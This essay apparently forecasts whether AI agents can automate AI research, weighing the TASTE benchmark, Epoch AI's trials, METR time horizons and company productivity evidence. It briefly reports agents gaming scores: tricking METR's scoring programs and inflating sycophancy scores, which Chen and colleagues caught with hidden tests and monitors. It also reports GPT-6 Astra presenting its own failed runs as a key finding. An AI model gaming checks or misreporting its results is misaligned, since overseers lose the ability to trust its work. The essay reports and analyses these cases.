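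*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which experiments are worth running by showing them two proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was highly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Fable 5.

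With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, about the spread expected if all of them were guessing. Fable 5 may have done a little better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

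Part of the problem was that the models often focused on how well each proposal answered the prompt it was written for, which was about a research problem. The researchers' instructions, which the models were also given, were not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' scores rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Better instructions or training might fix some of this without improving the models' judgment of research.

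The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 92 pairs are the cases people find easy. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a low score shows only that a model disagrees with experienced researchers, who could be wrong.

Epoch AI tested judgement more practically by giving models work its own staff do and grading it by the same standard it applies to them. The October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding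 about the models it was testing. The code had run, but a competent person would have seen from the output that something was wrong.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, at 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own research won't fix much.

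If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in less than a month. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. But a high average score doesn't rule out a single error that ruins a study. Hong and colleagues point out that people would have rejected or revised every output in the October round.

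### What separates the successes from the failures

The agents succeeded where they had a fast and trustworthy score. Speed matters because most of their ideas fail. Only about 3% of the changes in Karpathy's experiment helped, which was workable at five minutes a try but would be hopeless if each try took a month. Trustworthiness matters because an agent that makes hundreds of attempts will find any way to raise the score without improving the model. A kernel's speed is hard to fake, but a sycophancy score is much easier to inflate, so Chen and colleagues needed several benchmarks, a hidden test and monitors.

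Before the agents started, people decided which faults mattered and which benchmarks measured them fairly. This took a good deal of research judgement, and METR's staff found models poor at that kind of work. People keep a similar role inside AI companies, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

However, Owen's agents failed even though they could measure their progress and had plenty of computing power. The most likely reason is that they had to improve on a method that was already strong, and small gains are hard to tell from noise. Chen and colleagues' agents started with small models that nobody had specifically trained to avoid the fault in question, so there were probably easy gains left.

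Without a trustworthy score, an agent's errors may go unnoticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau et al., 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing it never try to deceive anyone. GPT-6 Astra made a harmless error of this sort when it misread an experiment. Epoch AI's staff caught the error because they knew how the experiment should have gone, but reviewers are less likely to know this when the research is new to everyone.

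### Does any case meet the strict question?

None of these cases would meet the strict question's criteria, even without its 2027 dates. The criteria require a new method that an agent found without human steering, that a developer used in a leading model, and that saved at least 5% of the training computation.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What the score measured | Who used the result | Why it falls short |
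|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, second version | The system, within the workshop's theme | Reviewers' opinion of the paper | No known user | The technique did not work |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's engineers | Speed or efficiency of code | Google, in its data centres and in training Gemini | Faster code for existing methods; 1% of training time |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy | Prediction of unseen text | Karpathy, in a small open project | Mostly tuning; not a leading model |
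| Ten alignment failures | Chen and colleagues | Share of the safety gap closed | No reported use in a released model | No adoption; no saving in computation |
| Matching SDPO | Owen | Gain compared with SDPO's | Nobody | No useful new method |

AlphaEvolve came closest on adoption, since Google used its code to train a leading model. Autoresearch came closest on measured gain, because its changes cut training time by 11% and worked on two sizes of model. The ten-failures experiment probably reached level 4 on autonomy, because agents devised the methods and a rule fixed in advance determined the winners. But only savings in computation count toward the strict question, so Anthropic could use one of those methods to make its next Claude model much safer without meeting it.

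## Extrapolating from the length of task that agents can finish

No agent has yet met the strict criteria, so a forecast for the end of 2027 depends on how much agents will improve in about a year. Forecasters often start from METR's time horizon, which has grown fairly steadily since 2019 and is measured in hours of human work, which are easy to picture. Projecting it a year ahead takes simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to work out what an agent with a time horizon of several weeks could do in a real research project.

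### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled people to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of each task's successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the set METR used for its chart up to May 2026, and say that each task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

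METR then gives each task to an agent six times, generally with the same instructions. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. The agent's own working time doesn't count, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than a person. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that people need:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

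Here α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the length at which log₂(*t*) equals α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the time horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). In METR's original data the 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% ones, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that β, each doubling of task length cuts the agent's odds of success by about 45%.

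A 50% time horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Extra attempts would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

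### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. The time horizon is the task length at which an agent goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, so when an agent solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones. Cotra noted in March that the human completion times for those tasks are also most often guesses. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

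In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, based on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

The title of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, rounds up generously, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR has therefore extended the scale to longer tasks partly by estimating how long they take instead of measuring it. This is understandable, because timing several people on a task of several weeks would be very expensive.

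### One year ahead

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, its length after *t* months is

H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where H₀ is today's value. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year contains 12/3.6, or 3.33, doublings. The time horizon grows about tenfold, from 27 hours to roughly 270. With a doubling time of seven months, a year contains 1.71 doublings, and the result is about 90 hours.

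| Success level | November 2026 | November 2027, doubling every 7 months | November 2027, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | About 90 hours, or just over 2 working weeks | About 270 hours, or nearly 7 working weeks |
| 80% | About 5 hours | About 18 hours, or just over 2 working days | About 54 hours, or 1.4 working weeks |

The 80% figures depend on the old ratio of one to five still holding. METR has found very similar growth at both levels, so the main effect of the stricter standard is that agents reach the same task lengths later. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a fivefold difference means a delay of a little over eight months.

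The right reliability level depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If a test immediately shows whether a kernel is faster, an agent that fails half the time is still useful, because its user can discard the failures. Someone who can't tell a sound analysis from a flawed one needs an agent with a success rate much higher than 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. If the fitted curve still held at 99%, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% time horizon of about eight minutes.

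### Which doubling time to use

The seven-month doubling time is a long-run average. METR (2026) recalculated it in January and got 196 days for the period from 2019 to 2025. Growth since 2024 has been nearly twice as fast, and a forecaster has to decide whether that faster growth will continue.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the same change in four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

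Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older language models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

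Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 roughly doubles the pace, so these results support the faster rate. This evidence is only partly independent, because METR's time horizon is one of the three measures that sped up. Several other curves also predicted well, including some that keep getting steeper, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up may be confined to work that is easy to check. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can verify an answer. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This kind of training is harder to apply to work that is harder to check.

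If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, growth could slow again. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they can't keep up that pace once it uses a large share. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is the better central guess for checkable tasks in 2027, and seven months is a reasonable slow case.

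### Errors in the human times

If the human times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the projected 270 hours could be anywhere from about three to sixteen working weeks. This would move the forecast date by only a little over four months, which is how long time horizons take to grow by a factor of 2.3 at the current rate.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, so a task that half the people failed can count as no longer than one that everyone finished. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out therefore makes agents look less capable than they are.

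An error that changes with task length would matter more, because it would distort the doubling time. Suppose METR's figure of about 50 minutes for March 2025 is right, but the tasks it now puts at 27 hours would take a specialist only 5.4 hours. The time horizon would then have grown about 6.5-fold instead of 32-fold, and the true doubling time would be nearly twice as long as it appears.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, suspects an error of this kind, reasoning that expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests the error could be in the opposite direction. If METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and time horizons have grown even faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

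Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes people, a tenfold increase in time horizon would not necessarily represent the same amount of progress each time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the growth in time horizon over that period probably overstates how much the models improved.

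Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of task length, which gives no reason to doubt more recent growth. But METR's old task set had far fewer very long tasks than short ones. A forecast of 270 hours assumes that this pattern holds for projects that take many weeks, for which there is almost no data.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin's larger complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, mostly for reasons METR had listed itself. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Its surroundings don't change unless it changes them, and a single mistake has serious consequences in few of the tasks. When METR rated its original tasks for messiness, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result. Those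 models are long out of date, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about today's agents, but agents may well still do worse on messy work than on tidy work.

Witkin also argues that the human times are too long. METR recruited many of its testers through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these testers. An agent that can do "five-hour" tasks may therefore replace only an hour or less of an experienced employee's time.

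METR accepts much of this. It says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people grade all of their work than when a program scores it. Its main defence is the trend, since time horizons in other fields started from different levels but grew at similar exponential rates. METR argued in its original paper that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would be doing software tasks of days or weeks within a decade.

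That defence works for a forecast about the next decade, but if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold error equals a year of progress. Someone who expects a seven-week time horizon in November 2027 could be right about the trend and still be a year too early in predicting when agents can do the kind of work that research involves.

Naam estimates that the gap is even wider than tenfold. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, Naam put the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. If real work trailed the benchmark by a fixed delay, that delay would be about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts, which would mean the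 delay is getting longer.

Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The extrapolations convert each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon rather than using METR's measurements. The 80% level is also hard to reach on real work, because some requests are unclear or impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over were impossible, no agent could do better than 80% at any task length. The exact ratio of 33 or 41 is therefore not very reliable. The direction of the gap is more credible, because Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

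### Are long projects just chains of short tasks?

If a six-week project splits into shorter tasks, an agent that can do each of them should be able to do all of it. The project's length is then no obstacle, since many agents can share the work. METR tries to exclude such projects from its measure. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

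AI research includes both kinds of work. Karpathy's agent could test 700 small changes to a training program because each test took five minutes and gave a clear score. Deciding whether to abandon an approach after two months of ambiguous results depends on everything that happened during them, so nobody can give part of that decision to a separate agent.

The risk of failure also compounds along a chain. If every hour carried the same independent risk, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 27-hour task would have about a one in a thousand chance of finishing a 270-hour task. A curve like METR's, with a β of 0.6, gives about 12%. Agents may do better than a simple chain predicts because they notice and fix some of their mistakes, or because task length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

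If the 12% success rate is right and attempts are independent, a company that ran 20 agents on the same seven-week project would have a 92% chance of at least one success, even with today's models. But GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, which suggests that attempts are far from independent. If an agent always misreads a certain kind of result, 20 copies of it will probably all make the same mistake. One such mistake is enough to make a project fail, and in research it is likely to come at a step that needs judgement.

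### METR's tests of judgement

METR does not treat long time horizons as proof that AI can automate research. It doubted that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, even though it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based that comparison mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly on a limited budget and on information from Anthropic.

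The November update also includes tests that no program can score. In one, models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. Designing an evaluation is realistic research work, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the measurement could mislead. In another test, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit the models' weak performance on TASTE and in Epoch AI's trial on its own work.

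The models are improving, however. Faisal reports that METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and that by November Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". METR would not have used any of the designs, so the bar must be lower than practical usefulness. Another improvement of the same size in 2027 might produce designs that METR would use. But verbal ratings don't show how large an improvement is, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind.

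Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. A forecaster therefore has no measured doubling time for research judgement to put into the formula. Using the 3.6 months from checkable tasks would assume that research judgement improves at the same rate, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

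## Reading the AI companies' evidence that their research is speeding up

METR has to invent tasks to test research judgement, but AI companies can watch agents do real research, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published much of what they saw. Spending and agent hours are the least direct measures of research progress, because they measure only what a company puts in. Counts of code and experiments are more direct, and the share of tasks that agents finish without help and researchers' estimates of how much faster they work are more direct still. The most direct measure is how fast the company's models improve, since better models are the purpose of the research. But a direct measure can still be unreliable. A company can count agent hours exactly, while a researcher's estimate of time saved may be little more than a guess.

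### Agent hours, code and experiments

According to OpenAI's September figures, its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a researcher worked, a number eWeek put in its headline. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, so one who kept three sessions busy all day would reach about the same number even if the results were useless. Slower agents also raise the figure, because an agent that takes twice as long on a task counts double.

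Spending has similar problems as evidence. Udinmwen reported that in November the heaviest users at OpenAI were running up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. At that rate, one person would use $5.75 million worth of computing in 250 working days. OpenAI would hardly allow this if it thought the agents were useless, so the bills are evidence that the company thinks they are useful, but only weak evidence of how useful they are.

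Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code. When code takes so little effort to produce, people also ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves, and these raise the count far more than they help the research.

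The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research, since most ideas in AI research succeed or fail in an experiment. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose along with the use of Codex. However, OpenAI's computing power also grew substantially in that period, as eWeek notes, and researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents. The average also leaves out anyone who ran no experiments, and it counts a careless test the same as one that settles an important question. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

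### Tasks that agents finish alone

Finished tasks are better evidence of progress than hours of effort. In November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That average covers very uneven results, which is why OpenAI called its post *The jagged frontier*. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for faults, but failed about 75% of the time on complex inference code, the software that runs a model after training. The high failure rate is a little surprising, since a program can often test whether such code works.

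The average can therefore change without any change in the agents. If a company gave its agents only these two kinds of task, and 40% were checks on training runs, the agents would succeed 47% of the time. If the share of checks rose to 60%, the success rate would rise to 57%, although the agents were no better at either job. The success rate can also stay down as agents improve, because researchers trust them with harder work. The figure covers only tasks that someone chose to hand over, and a researcher is unlikely to hand over a decision about what to study next. In September, high-level planning was still a small part of what OpenAI's agents did.

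A 46% success rate saves time only if the successes save more time than people spend giving instructions and checking results. If a task would take a researcher three hours and a failed attempt is worthless, giving it to an agent saves an average of about 1.4 hours before subtracting that time. Agents save more time when they succeed at longer tasks, but in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

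Anthropic's internal data also cover a more ambitious measure, the extent to which Claude leads research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated those data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the extrapolation with approval. But the forecast depends heavily on what "lead" means. An agent that runs a project somebody else chose may be at level 4 on the scale of autonomy, while one that chooses its own projects is at level 5.

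### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI, when they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

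That result is out of date as a measure of current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study which found that newer models speed developers up, and METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than its raw data suggested. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Many had also begun running several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR now regards this kind of trial as unreliable. The 2025 finding about self-reports still matters, though nobody knows whether people are as wrong about today's agents as they were about the earlier ones.

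Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains, including a fourfold productivity gain from a Mythos model in one survey. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. It also suggested that Anthropic should say so if it thought the survey meant little. The wording matters because someone asked about "productivity" might think of how much code they write, how many projects they finish or how valuable their results are, and AI could affect each of these very differently.

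Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence either way, because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

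### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Even an accurate report of a tenfold gain on some tasks would not mean that research was moving ten times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay as they were, so the project now takes 28 hours and moves about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

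1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI made the same 80 hours of work a hundred times faster instead of ten, the overall speedup would rise only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. It could never exceed 5 times, because the other 20 hours of work would take as long as before. Speeding up a larger share of the work helps much more. If 95% of the work went ten times faster, the project would move 6.9 times as fast.

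In AI research, the steps that stay slow include waiting for large training runs, agreeing on priorities and working out what a confusing result means. The formula assumes that these steps cannot overlap with the rest and that people want the same mix of work as before. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, a researcher can do something else while a model trains. But the formula explains how a company's engineers could honestly report enormous gains while its models improve only somewhat faster.

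### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast the models improve comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

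METR needed one scale on which to compare models from different years. A single benchmark can't provide it, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Anthropic's index, the AECI, applies the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index to many benchmarks at once. In a standard form of this method, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

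Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* reflects how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all the known scores puts every model and benchmark on the same scale, even though no model has taken every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic has included the index in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, since Claude Mythos Preview. At first it published only a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart.

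To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. Each line's slope is a rate of progress, and the acceleration factor is the later rate divided by the earlier one. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
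| Growth of the same index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error within one method of analysis. The factor for all developers, 1.4, lies outside that interval. According to METR, the two figures may differ because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the older scores were too low, Anthropic's true factor is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9.

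Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these models also rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and then continued at the old rate. Someone who looks only at the public models could still argue that. METR's access is an advantage here, since outsiders see a company's best models only after a delay.

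Epoch AI dates the speed-up that came with reasoning models to April 2024, when progress on its public index became 90% faster. METR's baseline period begins one month earlier, so METR compared the past year with a period that was already fast, which makes the recent acceleration more impressive. But the 2024 speed-up was just as large, and new training methods seem to explain it better than AI agents doing research. A factor of 1.9 alone therefore doesn't show that agents caused the recent acceleration.

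METR also lists reasons it could be wrong about the pace. Most of the benchmarks contain well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress may be slower on messier work. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, as happened with METR's own tasks.

### How METR got to 80%

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but it had no decisive evidence on the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation but leaves others, such as a larger staff, better data or a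 good new idea from people. Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasoning from the public version, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The 80% figure applies to the current pace. METR thinks factors other than AI probably had a larger influence when the speed-up began in late 2025. Both can be true because a burst of progress usually fades. A new training method brings quick gains, but once researchers use up the easy ones, the pace drops back unless something else sustains it. METR claims that AI is now the main thing sustaining it.

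The percentage is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. If the true factor is 1.4 and AI caused only half of the acceleration, AI raised the pace by just 20%.

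Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it all might not have settled the question.

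Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also disclosed its conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged, too, that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

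### Can a 2-fold acceleration fit a 12-fold gain for researchers?

Some Anthropic staff now say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress would require a gain of roughly this size.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, total growth is two units. For the total to double to four while computation still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms originally contributed twice as much as computation, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to two to three times because the size of the overall speed-up is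 uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing matter equally, so the rate of progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way.

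Cotra finds the match between 10 and 12 surprisingly good, but it is fairly weak evidence because the 10 depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. If labour had twice the weight of experimental computing instead of equal weight, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. Self-reports are the least reliable figures. But Cotra's calculation shows that a company whose models improve twice as fast has probably sped up its researchers by a factor of much more than two, so both figures could be right.

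### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic has a formal reason to care whether the factor is above or below 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research. The company reaches that threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two.

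*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for a doubling in the pace of progress to count. The pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cotra's calculation shows why making researchers twice as productive is not enough.

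According to the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less definite in the private version it gave METR. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

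The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure acceleration to within 2%, and a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" might well have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

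Anthropic's position changed within days. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to this because METR had just estimated a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. On 10 November, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

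There is a good argument for counting expectations, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old, and a company that waited for the results would take its precautions late. But expectations are harder to check, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also had reasons to be forthcoming, since a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but it adds little to METR's measurements.

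### Faster research under human direction

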